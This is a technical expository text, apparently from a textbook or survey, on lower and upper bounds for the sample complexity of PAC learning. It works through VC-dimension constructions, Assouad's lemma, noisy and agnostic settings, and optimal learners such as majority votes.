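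The proof combines the earlier counts, since neither fits this learner unchanged. It fixes the sample vector, as in the first count of this section, and then counts transcripts of the queries, as in the second. Counting 2^m outputs would be wrong because each positive example gives the learner a point of the hidden positive region, which can provide far more information than one yes-or-no answer.

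Suppose the learner gets M examples and M queries, and the class shatters a set X of n = 9M + 2 points. An opponent picks a subset U of X at random from all subsets with k = 4M + 1 points. The true function is 1 on U and 0 on the rest of X, and D is uniform on U. Because all the possible choices of U have the same size, each one that contains the M sampled points produces that sample vector with the same probability, k^(−M), so the examples give the learner no reason to prefer one such set to another. If the sizes varied, smaller sets would make the same examples more probable, and the learner could exploit this.

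The proof compares two numbers. Here C(a, b) stands for the number of ways to choose b things out of a.

1. The candidates are the sets U that contain every sampled point. If all M sampled points are different, there are C(n − M, k − M) = C(8M + 2, 3M + 1) candidates. Repeated points leave more.
2. With the sample fixed, the M answers can form at most 2^M transcripts, and each leads to one output. Let H be the set of points in X that the output labels 1.
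3. If the learner succeeds, H lies entirely inside U, because a false positive is forbidden. Since ε is below 1/2, H also misses fewer than half of the 4M + 1 points of U. It therefore contains at least 2M + 1 of them.
4. At most C(n − 2M − 1, k − 2M − 1) = C(7M + 1, 2M) sets of size k contain a given set of 2M + 1 points. So each transcript leads to success on at most that many hidden sets, and all the transcripts together on at most 2^M × C(7M + 1, 2M).

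Dividing the number of candidates by the number of successes per transcript gives a product of M + 1 fractions:

> C(8M + 2, 3M + 1) / C(7M + 1, 2M) = (7M + 2)/(2M + 1) × (7M + 3)/(2M + 2) × … × (8M + 2)/(3M + 1).

Every fraction is at least 2, so the product is at least 2^(M+1). With 2^M transcripts, the learner therefore succeeds on at most half of the candidates. This holds for every sample vector, and Yao's principle extends it to randomized learners. Thus no learner with δ below 1/2 exists if the VC dimension is at least 9M + 2, so M must be at least (VC dimension − 1)/9.

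When M = 1, there are 11 points, and the hidden set contains five of them. One positive example leaves C(10, 4) = 210 candidates, because the other four members can be any of the remaining ten points. One query gives two possible transcripts. A successful output must contain at least three members of the hidden set, and C(8, 2) = 28 five-point sets contain any given three points. The learner can therefore succeed on at most 2 × 28 = 56 of the 210 candidates, or about 27%.

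Listing the cases shows that the true maximum is 49 successes, a little lower than the bound. If the learner asks about a new point and the answer is yes, it can output that point, the example and a third point, which succeeds on 28 sets. If the answer is no, the hidden set does not contain that point, and the best output succeeds on only C(7, 2) = 21 sets. The general proof uses only the number of answers, not their content, so the bound would also hold if the learner could ask arbitrary yes-or-no questions about U.

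The constant 9 has plenty of slack. The formulas allow success on close to the required half of candidates only when M = 1, and when M = 10 they allow it on just 0.6%. With this constant, a class of VC dimension 1,001 requires at least 112 examples or 112 queries.

This lower bound does not determine which classes are learnable in Valiant's model. Hanneke and colleagues give a class on an infinite domain that contains the function that is 1 everywhere and, for each point v, the function that is 0 only at v. No function in the class has two 0s, so the class shatters no set of two points, its VC dimension is 1, and the bound is zero. Yet no learner succeeds on it, because after any number of positive examples and positive answers, any unchecked point could still be the single 0. Labelling only the checked points 1 avoids false positives, but if D spreads its probability over enough points,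 the checked ones have almost none of it. An ordinary PAC learner, which may make a few false positives, learns this class from a modest number of examples.

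## Weighting the points to bring in the accuracy demanded

When all points in the shattered set have equal probability, the averaging formula never requires more examples than the set has points. For a class of VC dimension 11 and δ = 0.01, the formula requires 9 examples at ε = 0.1 and 11 at ε = 0.001.

The learning problems themselves are easy, so a more careful count would not fix this. Once ε is below 1/11, the learner must get all 11 labels right, because one mistake already makes the error larger than ε. A learner that memorizes its sample and tosses a coin at unseen points gets all 11 right with probability above 99% after 67 examples, because by then it has usually seen every point. Those 67 examples are enough whether ε is 0.01 or one in a billion. For a smaller ε to require more examples, the opponent has to make some points rare.

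### One heavy point

In 1989 Ehrenfeucht, Haussler and colleagues did this in *A General Lower Bound on the Number of Examples Needed for Learning* by putting most of the probability on a single point. Let k be the VC dimension minus 1. The shattered set then consists of one heavy point x₀ and k light points, with probabilities

> D(x₀) = 1 − 8ε, and D(x) = 8ε/k for each light point x.

This weighting requires ε ≤ 1/8. The opponent uses only the 2^k patterns that give x₀ the label 1, so drawing x₀ teaches the learner nothing. We may assume that the learner labels x₀ correctly, since a mistake there would only add to its error. On average, a fraction 8ε of the draws land on light points, so the learner needs 1/(8ε) times as many examples to collect the same number of useful labels.

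A sample vector is poor if it contains at most k/2 different light points. The main lemma is that, for some pattern, the learner's error exceeds ε with probability at least 1/7 of the probability that the sample is poor.

1. Fix a poor sample vector. It misses at least k/2 light points, and by the pairing argument the learner is wrong at each of these for half of the patterns. Averaged over patterns, the learner therefore mislabels at least k/4 light points.
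2. Each such mistake adds 8ε/k to the error, so the error averaged over patterns is at least 2ε.
3. This holds for every poor sample vector and every outcome of the learner's coin tosses. Whether a sample vector is poor does not depend on the labels, so we can average over all poor vectors and then pick one pattern on which the average error, given a poor sample, is at least 2ε.
4. The error never exceeds 8ε, the total probability of the light points. If p is the probability, given a poor sample, that the error on this pattern exceeds ε, then 2ε ≤ 8εp + ε(1 − p), so p is at least 1/7.

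This is the step that gave 1/7 in the basic proof, with the average error, the threshold and the largest possible error all multiplied by 8ε. The proof needs the cap of 8ε on the error, because with a cap of 1, step 4 would give only p ≥ ε/(1 − ε), which tends to 0 as ε does.

It remains to show that poor samples are common. Suppose that m = k/(32ε). The expected number of draws that land on light points is then 8ε × k/(32ε) = k/4. A sample can avoid being poor only if more than k/2 draws land there, which is over twice the expected number. A standard tail inequality (a Chernoff bound) limits the probability of this to e^(−k/12), which is about 0.920 for k = 1 and smaller for larger k. A sample is therefore poor with probability at least 0.0799, and a seventh of that is 0.0114. This is larger than δ whenever δ ≤ 1/100, so the learner breaks its guarantee. With fewer examples, poor samples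 are even more likely. For any class of VC dimension at least 2, every learner that meets ε ≤ 1/8 and δ ≤ 1/100 therefore needs

> m ≥ (VC dimension − 1)/(32ε).

In the earlier bound of Blumer and colleagues, the VC dimension and 1/ε appeared in separate terms. Here they multiply each other.

The condition δ ≤ 1/100 comes from the case of a single light point. With several, the proof gives a larger lower bound on the failure probability. With ten light points, ε = 0.01 and 31 examples, more than five draws land on light points only 3.4% of the time, so the learner fails with probability at least 13.8%.

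Ehrenfeucht and colleagues made no serious attempt to find the best constants. Devroye and Lugosi replace the 32 by 12, for δ ≤ 1/20 and ε ≤ 1/2. They give each light point probability 1/m and avoid the step from average to probability. Among any number of fair coin tosses, at least half come up heads with probability at least 1/2. So if the sample misses at least 2εm light points, the learner mislabels at least εm of them with probability at least 1/2, and its error is then at least ε. On average, the sample misses more than a third of the light points, and a version of Chebyshev's inequality shows that it misses at least a sixth with probability at least 1/10. A sixth of the k light points is at least 2εm when m ≤ k/(12ε), so the learner then fails with probability at least 1/2 × 1/10 = 1/20.

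The opponent sometimes does better with equal weights than with a heavy point. For half-spaces in 1,000 dimensions with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the formula of Devroye and Lugosi requires 834 examples, while the exact count with equal weights gave about 1,750. At ε = 0.001, the formula requires 83,334. With equal weights, the opponent can never force more than about 9,200 at this δ, because after that many examples the learner has probably seen all the points or guessed the few remaining labels correctly.

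### The average error after m examples

The same construction gives a lower bound on the expected error, without any ε or δ. Suppose that m ≥ k. Give each of the k light points probability 1/m and put the rest on the heavy point. A light point contributes to the error only if the sample misses it and the learner then guesses its label wrongly. Averaged over patterns and samples, the error is therefore at least

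> k × (1/m) × (1 − 1/m)^m × 1/2 ≥ (k/(2em)) × (1 − 1/m).

The factor k/m is the total probability of the light points. The factor 1/e, about 0.37, is roughly the probability that m draws all miss a given light point, and 1/2 is the probability of a wrong guess. The last factor, 1 − 1/m, corrects for (1 − 1/m)^m being slightly below 1/e. It is close to 1 for large m, so some pattern gives the learner an average error of at least about (VC dimension − 1)/(2em).

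A light point of probability p adds p(1 − p)^m/2 to the average error. If p is much larger than 1/m, the sample almost certainly contains the point, and if p is much smaller, a mistake there adds almost nothing to the error. The point's contribution is largest at p = 1/(m + 1), which explains the choice of 1/m. The opponent therefore makes the light points rarer as the learner gets more data.

Ehrenfeucht and colleagues restate this bound as a sample size. With fewer than k/(2eε) examples, the learner's average error is at least ε on some problem. For k = 10 and ε = 0.01, a learner needs about 184 examples to bring its average error below 1%.

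A matching guarantee for the average error dates from 1990, when Haussler, Littlestone and Warmuth, in *Predicting {0,1}-Functions on Randomly Drawn Points*, constructed prediction strategies whose average error is within a constant factor of the best possible. *The One-Inclusion Graph Algorithm is Near-Optimal for the Prediction Model of Learning* (2001) showed that the guarantee for their general-purpose algorithm is optimal up to a factor that tends to 1.

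### The cost of confidence

None of these bounds grows as δ shrinks, although a learner that must almost never fail surely needs more data. The proof of this uses an opponent with only two functions, f and g, that agree at some point a and differ at some point b. Any class with at least three functions contains such a pair, because two different functions cannot both be the exact opposite of a third.

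Blumer and colleagues put probability ε on b and the remaining 1 − ε on a. With probability (1 − ε)^m, all m draws are a. The learner then receives the same sample whether the true function is f or g, and its prediction at b is wrong for one of them, which makes its error at least ε. Moving a little more probability to b pushes the error above ε. A learner that meets ε and δ therefore needs (1 − ε)^m ≤ δ, or

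> m ≥ ln(1/δ)/(−ln(1 − ε)) ≥ ((1 − ε)/ε) ln(1/δ).

This argument assumes a deterministic learner. A randomized learner can choose its label for b by a coin toss, which halves its probability of failure on the worse of the two functions. The δ in the formula then becomes 2δ, which lowers the bound by at most about (ln 2)/ε examples and leaves its form unchanged.

### The bounds at VC dimension 11

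For a class of VC dimension 11 with ε = δ = 0.01, the three arguments give these minimum sample sizes:

| Argument | Formula | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | d(1 − 2(ε(1 − δ) + δ)) | 11 |
| One heavy point | (d − 1)/(32ε) | 32 |
| Two functions | ((1 − ε)/ε) ln(1/δ) | 456 |

The 11 means a learner needs about as many examples as there are points in the shattered set. This number would be the same if the permitted error were a thousand times smaller.

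The figure of 32 draws would double if ε were halved. It is small mainly because the proof understates how often the learner fails. On average, fewer than three of the 32 draws land on light points, and with so few the learner fails far more often than 1% of the time. Using Devroye and Lugosi's constant raises the figure to 84.

The 456 does not depend on the VC dimension, so it would be the same for thresholds. It is roughly the number of draws needed for an event of probability 1% to occur at least once with probability 99%. The unsimplified formula gives 459, or 390 for randomized learners. At this δ, the heavy-point bound exceeds 456 only when the VC dimension is at least 147. A learner must satisfy all the bounds, so the largest is the effective lower bound. Authors often write the sum of the two terms instead. The sum is at most twice the larger term, so this changes only the constant.

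Combining the heavy point with the count of successful pairs gives a better bound. Suppose each of ten light points has probability just above 0.01 and the heavy point has the rest, nearly 0.9, so that a single mistake makes the learner fail. If the sample misses u light points, the learner labels all of them correctly for at most one pattern in 2^u. Averaging over sample vectors shows that after 617 examples, every learner fails with probability just above 1% on some pattern. So any learner, even a randomized one, needs at least 618 examples. For k light points, this bound is roughly (1/ε) ln(k/(2δ)). It grows only with the logarithm of k, so the 1989 bound is stronger for rich classes.

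### How near this is to the truth

For a finite class H, Blumer and colleagues prove that any learner which returns a function from H consistent with its sample succeeds once it has more than (1/ε) ln(|H|/δ) examples. A function with error above ε agrees with all m examples with probability at most (1 − ε)^m, and summing this bound over H gives the result. The smallest class of VC dimension 11 consists of all 2,048 labellings of 11 points. For that class 1,223 examples are enough, so the lower bound of 618 is within a factor of two of the number needed.

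Ehrenfeucht and colleagues use the same theorem to show that their bound has the right order for several classes of logical rules. One is the class of monomials, rules such as "x₁ and not x₃" over n yes-or-no variables. This class shatters the n inputs in which exactly one variable is 0, because for any group of these inputs, the conjunction of the variables that are 1 throughout the group labels the group 1 and the other inputs 0. A learner therefore needs a number of examples proportional to n/ε. Since there are about 3^n monomials, the theorem for finite classes gives an upper bound that is also proportional to n/ε when δ is fixed.

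For an arbitrary class of VC dimension d, Blumer and colleagues proved that a consistent learner that returns a member of the class needs at most the larger of (4/ε) log₂(2/δ) and (8d/ε) log₂(13/ε) examples. In the worked case this is about 91,000. The formula has a factor of log(1/ε) that the lower bound lacks, and for some classes, some consistent learners need that factor. The 1989 paper ended with the question of whether another learner could avoid it.

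The answer took 26 years, and it came from letting several classifiers vote. Suppose that one classifier has error e, and a second one is trained on m fresh examples. About em of these examples fall in the region where the first classifier is wrong. Since the second classifier fits them, its error within that region is at most about (d/(em)) log(em/d). Multiplying by e gives the probability that both are wrong at a random point:

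> about (d/m) log(em/d).

The error e now appears only inside the logarithm. For an ordinary consistent learner, e is about (d/m) log(m/d), so the logarithm shrinks to the logarithm of a logarithm. *An Almost Optimal PAC Algorithm* (Simon, 2015) repeats this step with more voters, until the extra factor grows only extremely slowly. *The Optimal Sample Complexity of PAC Learning* (Hanneke, 2015) removes the factor. In its recursive scheme, the first classifier is itself a majority vote with error at most a constant times d/m when δ is fixed, so the logarithm is a constant too. The training sets overlap heavily, so each voter still gets plenty of data.

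The required number of examples is therefore of order (d + ln(1/δ))/ε, and the 1989 construction and the two-function argument together give a lower bound of this form. Aigner-Horev, Rosenberg and Weiss (2026), in *The Sample Complexity of Distributionally Robust PAC Learning under Cressie–Read Divergences*, state this as the classical rate for every class with at least three functions and a finite VC dimension.

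Hanneke's guarantee, (1800/ε)(d + ln(18/δ)), has large constants. In the worked case it requires about 3.3 million examples, compared with about 91,000 for the older guarantee, and it becomes the smaller of the two only when ε is below 10^(−66). The large constants are a weakness of the analysis, and the learner may well succeed with far fewer examples. The proven requirement for an arbitrary class in the worked case therefore lies between 618 and about 91,000 examples.

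Later work has simplified the learner. Bagging, introduced in 1996, trains classifiers on random resamples of the data and combines them by vote. *Bagging is an Optimal PAC Learner* (Larsen, 2022) proved that it also achieves the optimal order, with only a logarithmic number of resamples. *Majority-of-Three is Optimal* (Rawal and Zhivotovskiy, 2026) splits the sample into three equal blocks, trains any consistent classifier on each, and takes the majority vote. The vote is wrong only where at least two classifiers are wrong, so its error is at most the sum, over the three pairs, of the probability that both are wrong. The proof shows that each of these probabilities is small enough. The constant is ten million, which would mean about 16 billion examples in the worked case. *The optimal information complexity of VC learning* (2026) reaches the optimal order with a randomized vote of five,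 by bounding how much the learner's mistakes reveal about which examples it trained on.

Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues (2026) still use this weighting idea to prove a lower bound in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity of Deterministic Agnostic PAC Learning*, spreading a small total probability evenly over many points. A learner in their setting can also memorize every label it has seen, so the difficulty has to come from points outside the sample.

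### What a bound for all learners misses

A majority vote of functions from a class can fall outside the class, so these optimal learners are improper. A proper learner sometimes needs more examples.

Let the domain have 100 points, and let H consist of the 100 functions that label exactly one point 1. No function labels two points 1, so the VC dimension is 1. For ε = 0.01, the opponent picks a point t at random as the one with label 1 and spreads D evenly over the other 99. Every example has the label 0. A proper learner must still label some point 1, and if it picks any point except t, its error is 1/99, just above ε. The sample rules out only the points it contains. If the sample misses u of the 99 points, the learner has u + 1 equally likely candidates for t and picks the right one with probability 1/(u + 1). To succeed with probability 99%, the learner has to see practically all 99 points,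 which takes 838 examples.

An improper learner can predict 0 everywhere until it sees an example labelled 1. It fails only if t has probability above 0.01 and never appears in the sample, so 459 examples are enough for every distribution. A majority vote over three different functions from H can also predict 0 everywhere, because no two of them are 1 at the same point.

On a larger domain, the opponent can use about 1/ε points for any ε. Seeing nearly all of them takes about (1/ε) ln(1/ε) draws, which gives the extra logarithm. The averaging proof cannot produce this logarithm because it allows the learner to output any label pattern, including the all-zeros pattern with which the improper learner succeeds here.

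*Proper Learning, Helly Number, and an Optimal SVM Bound* (Bousquet, Hanneke and colleagues, 2020) reports that for every VC dimension d there are classes on which proper learners need on the order of (d/ε) log(1/ε) examples, plus the usual (1/ε) log(1/δ). The gap between proper and unrestricted learners cannot exceed this logarithmic factor, because the general guarantee for consistent learners also covers proper ones. *Efficient Optimal PAC Learning* (2025) contrasts this lower bound for proper learners with the 1989 bound, which holds for all learners.

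Many classes have no such gap. *Optimal Randomized Proper Online Learning* (2026) finds a similar split when the learner predicts labels one after another, with proper learners doing worse on some classes but not on others. For learning from random samples, Bousquet and colleagues trace the difference to the dual Helly number. This is the smallest k such that, whenever no function in H fits a set of labelled points, the set has a subset of at most k points that no function in H fits. In the example it is 100, because no function in H labels all 100 points 0, but for any 99 of them some function does. Under general conditions on the class, some proper learner achieves the optimal dependence on ε if and only if this number is finite.

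The number is finite for half-spaces. Bousquet and colleagues prove that the support vector machine, a proper learner that chooses the boundary with the widest margin, needs only on the order of n/ε + (1/ε) log(1/δ) examples to learn half-spaces in n dimensions. This settled a question Vapnik and Chervonenkis raised in 1974. Proper learners are also optimal for classes in which the overlap of two positive regions is also the positive region of some function in the class. Rectangles have this property, and the smallest-rectangle learner achieves the optimal order.

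## When labels are noisy

In the noiseless constructions, seeing a point once reveals its label, so the opponent had to make some points rare before a smaller ε could force the learner to use more examples. With random labels, all the points can be common, because a learner that has seen a point's label once, or even five times, may still be wrong about which label is more likely there.

### A coin at every point

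As before, H shatters d points and the marginal is uniform on them. Each label pattern now defines a learning problem with random labels. Each time a point is drawn, in training or in testing, we independently choose the pattern's label for it with probability 1/2 + γ and the other label with probability 1/2 − γ. Setting γ = 1/2 gives the noiseless problem.

The best possible rule predicts the pattern label everywhere and has error 1/2 − γ. H contains a function that does this, because it shatters the points. At a point where the learner's prediction differs from the pattern, its probability of error is 1/2 + γ instead of 1/2 − γ, so a wrong guess costs 2γ there. The excess error, which is what the agnostic guarantee limits, is therefore

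> excess error = 2γ × (number of points guessed wrongly)/d.

Take γ = 0.1, so that each label agrees with the pattern 60% of the time. A learner that sees a point once and copies the label guesses the pattern wrongly with probability 40%. A second draw does not help at all. Both labels are misleading 16% of the time, and 48% of the time they disagree and leave the learner to guess, which adds another 24%. With five draws the natural rule is a majority vote, which is wrong when three or more of the five labels mislead:

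> 10 × 0.4³ × 0.6² + 5 × 0.4⁴ × 0.6 + 0.4⁵ ≈ 0.317.

With five draws at each point, the vote is wrong at 31.7% of the points on average, so the excess error is 0.2 × 0.317, or about 0.063. Without noise, the same sample would leave no mistakes, but here it takes roughly 65 draws per point to bring the average share of points where the vote is wrong below 5%.

### Assouad's lemma

The remaining step is to show that no learner can do better than the vote. The pairing argument does not apply directly because it relies on two patterns that give the learner exactly the same sample, and with noise every pattern can produce every labelling of the sampled points. But two patterns that differ at only one point still produce most samples with similar probabilities, and a bound follows from this by a lemma that Patrice Assouad published in 1983.

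Let P_b(S) be the probability of the sample S when the pattern is b. The overlap of two patterns b and b′ is the sum, over all samples S, of the smaller of P_b(S) and P_b′(S). The overlap is 1 if both patterns give every sample the same probability, and 0 if the sample always determines which of them is true. Two patterns are neighbours if they differ at exactly one point.

> **Assouad's lemma.** For every learner, the expected number of points it guesses wrongly, averaged over all 2^d patterns, is at least d/2 times the smallest overlap between neighbours.

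1. Fix a point v and two neighbours b and b′ that differ there. Given a sample S, a deterministic learner predicts one label at v, which is wrong for b or for b′. So S adds either P_b(S) to the probability of a wrong guess under b, or P_b′(S) to the probability of a wrong guess under b′. Either way it adds at least the smaller of the two.
2. Summing over all samples, the two probabilities of a wrong guess at v add up to at least the overlap of b and b′. Their average is at least half of it.
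3. The 2^d patterns split into 2^(d−1) pairs of this kind. Averaged over all patterns, the learner is therefore wrong at v with probability at least half the smallest overlap.
4. Adding over the d points gives the lemma.

For a randomized learner, we fix the coin tosses first, as in the basic proof. With clean labels, a sample that contains v has probability zero under one of the two neighbours, so the overlap is the probability that the sample misses v. The lemma then gives an average error of at least (1/2)(1 − 1/d)^m, which is the exact average error found earlier for learners that memorize.

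The proof requires only that neighbouring patterns, which differ at a single point, be hard to tell apart. With 1,000 points and five draws at each, a learner can distinguish the all-ones pattern from the all-zeros pattern with near certainty, since about 3,000 of the 5,000 labels agree with the true pattern. But only the five labels at the point where two neighbours differ can help it choose between them.

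For the coin family we can compute the overlap exactly. The choice of points and the labels at all points except v are equally probable under both neighbours, so only the labels at v matter. Suppose that v is drawn k times, and let e(k) be the probability that a majority vote over k labels is wrong, with ties broken by a fair coin. A sample is more probable under the neighbour that agrees with the majority at v, so the smaller probabilities add up to the probability that the vote is wrong under b plus the probability that it is wrong under b′, which is 2e(k). Half the overlap is therefore the average of e(k) over the random value of k. This is also the majority vote's probability of error at v, so the majority vote attains the bound.

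So with five draws at each point, every learner has an average excess error of at least 0.063 on some pattern. If 5d examples fall at random instead, some points get more than five draws and some fewer, which slightly increases the learner's error. With many points, the vote is then wrong at 33.1% of them, and the excess error is 0.066.

### Choosing the bias

The opponent also chooses γ. When γ is small, a wrong guess adds almost nothing to the learner's error. A larger γ makes each wrong guess add more, but it also makes the pattern easier to read from the labels. The table shows the outcome with five draws at each point.

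| γ | Cost of a wrong guess | Majority vote wrong | Excess error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.02 | 48.1% | 0.010 |
| 0.05 | 0.1 | 40.7% | 0.041 |
| 0.10 | 0.2 | 31.7% | 0.063 |
| 0.15 | 0.3 | 23.5% | 0.071 |
| 0.20 | 0.4 | 16.3% | 0.065 |
| 0.30 | 0.6 | 5.8% | 0.035 |
| 0.50 | 1 | 0% | 0 |

The best choice is close to 0.15. For a general sample size we need a lower bound on e(k), and Kontorovich and Pinelis (2018), in *Exact Lower Bounds for the Agnostic Probably-Approximately-Correct (PAC) Machine Learning Model*, use a simple one:

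> e(k) ≥ (1 − 2γ√k)/2.

To prove the bound, suppose k is odd and each of the k labels is independently 1 with probability p. As p rises from 1/2 − γ to 1/2 + γ, the probability that 1 wins the vote rises from e(k) to 1 − e(k). Its derivative in p is the expected number of decisive labels, those for which the other k − 1 labels split evenly. This expected number is at most √k. Since p increases by 2γ, the total rise, 1 − 2e(k), is at most 2γ√k. For even k, the vote is as accurate as with k − 1 labels, so the bound still holds.

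A point gets m/d draws on average, and the average of √k is at most the square root of the average of k. The average excess error is therefore at least γ(1 − 2γ√(m/d)). This expression is largest at γ = (1/4)√(d/m), which is a legitimate choice once m ≥ d/4, and there it equals

> (1/8)√(d/m).

So a learner whose average excess error is at most ε on every problem needs m ≥ d/(64ε²). The bound depends on ε² because the opponent sets γ in proportion to ε, and it takes on the order of 1/γ² tosses to tell which way a coin with bias γ leans. The factor of d appears because the learner has d coins to examine. The opponent doesn't need a heavy point here, since equal weights already give a bound that grows without limit as ε shrinks.

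For half-spaces in 1,000 dimensions and ε = 0.01, the formula requires about 156,000 examples. With clean labels, the heavy-point bound on the average error requires about 18,400.

### The sharpest constant

The factor 1/8 is close to the best possible. Suppose that the sample contains many draws at each point, on average ν = m/d of them. The margin of the vote at a point (labels for the pattern minus labels against it) then has mean 2γν and standard deviation about √ν. By the normal approximation, the vote is wrong with the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds z = 2γ√ν. Multiplying by the cost 2γ = z/√ν gives

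> excess error ≈ (z/√ν) × P(standard normal > z).

The product z × P(standard normal > z) reaches its maximum, 0.16997, at z ≈ 0.752. The opponent's best bias is therefore 2γ ≈ 0.752√(d/m), at which the vote is wrong about 22.6% of the time. Kontorovich and Pinelis prove that the resulting bound of 0.16997√(d/m) is exact in the limit of large m/d. No learner can do better in the worst case, and the majority vote does equally well on the class of all patterns on d points, so no larger constant can hold for every class of VC dimension d. In the half-space example, this constant raises the requirement from 156,000 to roughly 290,000. The limit is also a good guide for small samples, since the coin family gives 0.1747 with 20 points and 50 examples.

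They also identify a learner that is exactly optimal for every m and d. It predicts the majority label at each point, breaks a tie in favour of the first label it saw there, and tosses a fair coin only at points it has never seen. Its average excess error depends on γ and the weights of the points but not on the pattern, much as the coin-tossing learner had the same error on all 16 patterns in the four-point example.

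The textbook by Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David gives 8d/ε² as a lower bound on the number of examples. Kontorovich and Pinelis found a mistake in the calculation and report that the proof yields d/(512ε²), which is 4,096 times smaller. The textbook's bound is too high, because with 8d/ε² examples, a majority vote on the class of all patterns has an average excess error of only about 0.06ε.

### The probability of a large excess error

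Converting a lower bound on the average error into one on the probability of failure again uses the cap on the error. Zhang (2019), in the lecture notes *Information-theoretic lower bounds of PAC sample complexity*, sets γ = 2ε, so the excess error lies between 0 and 4ε. If m ≤ d/(1600ε²), neighbours overlap by at least 7/8, and Assouad's lemma gives an average excess error of at least (4ε/d) × (d/2) × (7/8) = 7ε/4. Since the excess error is at most 4ε, the same conversion used for the heavy point shows that it exceeds ε with probability at least 1/4.

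Zhang bounds the overlap using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much evidence the labels give for one pattern over another. Bounding e(k) using the decisive labels gives a slightly better result, with 1,024 in place of 1,600. Kontorovich and Pinelis also improve the best earlier result of this type, in which the excess error exceeds √(d/(320m)) with probability at least 1/64 once m is at least 12.8d. They either raise the probability to 0.238 or keep it at 1/64 and lower the 320 to 41.3.

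The confidence δ enters through a single point that carries all the probability. Its coin shows 1 with probability either 1/2 + ε or 1/2 − ε, and guessing the wrong direction costs 2ε. Zhang shows that with at most (1/(8ε²)) ln(1/(16δ)) examples, any learner guesses wrongly with probability above δ for one of the two coins. At ε = δ = 0.01 the learner therefore needs at least 2,291 examples, compared with 456 in the two-function argument for clean labels. Taking the two constructions together, the number of examples must be at least of order

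> (d + ln(1/δ))/ε².

### Learners that match the bound

When labels are noisy, empirical risk minimization, which chooses the function in H that makes the fewest mistakes on the sample, achieves this order. Zou (2026), in *The Optimal Sample Complexity of Agnostic PAC Learning for Partial Concept Classes*, credits Talagrand (1994) with the proof that it is optimal here. When labels are clean, some consistent learners need an extra logarithmic factor.

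Zou proves the same order for partial classes, whose functions may be undefined at some points, such as half-spaces that are undefined within a certain distance of their boundary. An undefined prediction counts as a mistake. The lower bound carries over unchanged, because the functions in the class must still produce every pattern of 0s and 1s on a shattered set. Empirical risk minimization can fail on such classes, so the proof uses a different learner.

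*The Optimal Sample Complexity of Pointwise Replicable Agnostic Learning* (Zhang, 2026) uses the same coins. It requires that two runs of the learner with the same internal randomness but fresh samples disagree at any given point with probability at most ρ, and shows that the number of examples needed is then of order d/(ρ²ε²) + ln(1/δ)/ε².

### Between clean and noisy labels

So far each point's label has come from a nearly fair coin, so even the best function in the class had an error near 1/2. In practice the best function's error, L*, may be only 1%. The excess error is of order d/m when L* = 0 and √(d/m) when L* is near 1/2. The heavy point from the noiseless construction lets us handle the values of L* in between.

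Give the heavy point a fixed, clean label, and spread a total probability w evenly over the other d − 1 points, each with its coin. The best function errs only at the light points, so L* = w(1/2 − γ), which means that w is at least 2L*. Each light point now gets mw/(d − 1) draws on average, and a wrong guess everywhere on the light points costs 2γw. Repeating the calculation above with these values gives

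> average excess error ≥ (1/8)√(w(d − 1)/m) ≥ (1/8)√(2L*(d − 1)/m),

provided that the light points are drawn often enough and L* is not too close to 1/2. Devroye and Lugosi proved a bound of this form in 1995, with a smaller constant, by measuring how far apart neighbours are in Hellinger distance, another gauge of the overlap. Once m falls below roughly 2(d − 1)/L*, a bound of order (d − 1)/m takes over, as in the noiseless case. They also show that for ε ≤ L* ≤ 1/4, confidence alone requires (L*/(4ε²)) ln(1/(4δ)) examples.

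Mathiasen, Qian and Zhivotovskiy (2026), in *An Optimal Agnostic PAC Algorithm*, credit the lower bounds across this range to Devroye, Györfi and Lugosi, and assemble the pieces into one formula. For some constant c and every learner, some class of VC dimension d and some distribution with best error L* make the excess error, with probability at least δ, as large as

> c × (√(L*(d + ln(1/δ))/m) + (d + ln(1/δ))/m).

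Solving for m shows that the learner needs on the order of (d + ln(1/δ)) × (L*/ε² + 1/ε) examples. Noise adds little to this requirement as long as L* is below ε. At ε = 0.01, ignoring constants, a best error L* of 0.001 adds 10% to the noiseless requirement, 0.01 doubles it, and 0.1 multiplies it by 11.

Until August 2026, nobody knew whether any learner achieves this formula over the whole range. The known guarantee for empirical risk minimization has extra logarithmic factors in both terms, and Hanneke, Larsen and Zhivotovskiy had removed the factor from only the first term. Mathiasen and colleagues then constructed a learner that matches both terms up to constants.

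Mathiasen and colleagues start from the same pairs of patterns as the lower bounds. Suppose the learner knows n points and all their labels except the one at v. Two patterns fit these labels, and they differ only at v. The learner must be wrong for one of them, but it can choose which. Its choices for all such pairs determine how many mistakes it makes on each pattern when each label is hidden in turn. They show that the learner can choose so that it makes at most r + 120√(dr) + 7202d mistakes on any pattern at Hamming distance r from the nearest function in the class. Since r is the number of mistakes that the best function makes on these points, this is the required bound for predicting one hidden label.

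To prove that such choices exist, they take a random half of the points that does not include v, fit the best function in the class to that half, and check the label that function gives v. The fit does not depend on the hidden label, so it is wrong for exactly one of the two neighbours. Averaging over random halves divides each mistake between the neighbours in shares that add up to 1, and a theorem on matchings turns these shares into definite choices. The final learner averages the predictions from samples of increasing size and uses fresh data to set the threshold between 0 and 1.

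The constant in the guarantee is 7 × 10⁸. In the worked case from the noiseless setting (VC dimension 11, ε = δ = 0.01, L* = 0), the guarantee would require about a trillion examples. The theorem therefore establishes how the number of examples needed grows, but is of little use for estimating the number itself.

### Imperfect functions without random labels

The agnostic setting also covers problems in which each point has one fixed label but no function in H labels every point correctly. Seeing a point once is then enough to determine its label, which appears to rule out the coin family. Ben-David and colleagues study when the factor 1/ε² remains.

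The opponent can imitate a coin by replacing one shattered point with a large group of points. The functions in H label the whole group 1 or the whole group 0, while the true labels follow the pattern on a share 1/2 + γ of the group and contradict it on the rest. If the group is so large that the sample almost never contains the same point twice, the labels look like independent tosses, and memorizing them covers a negligible part of the group. For this to work, H must contain functions that disagree on very many points. The diameter K of a class is the largest number of points on which two of its functions disagree. Ben-David and colleagues report an earlier result of Ben-David and Urner (2014) that every class of infinite diameter needs at least on the order of ln(1/δ)/ε² examples, and that for each d some class of VC dimension d needs (d + ln(1/δ))/ε².

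For finite K they prove that on the order of K^(1/3) d^(2/3)/ε examples are enough when δ is fixed, up to logarithmic factors, and that some classes need that many. Two functions are enough to show the balance that produces the cube root. Suppose the two functions disagree on K points of total probability w, and the sample contains s of these points.

- The labels do not reveal which function is better as long as s is below about 1/γ².
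- A learner that memorizes s labels and guesses the others has error w(1/2 − s/(2K)) on the group, while the better function has error w(1/2 − γ). Memorizing therefore catches up with the better function once s reaches 2γK.

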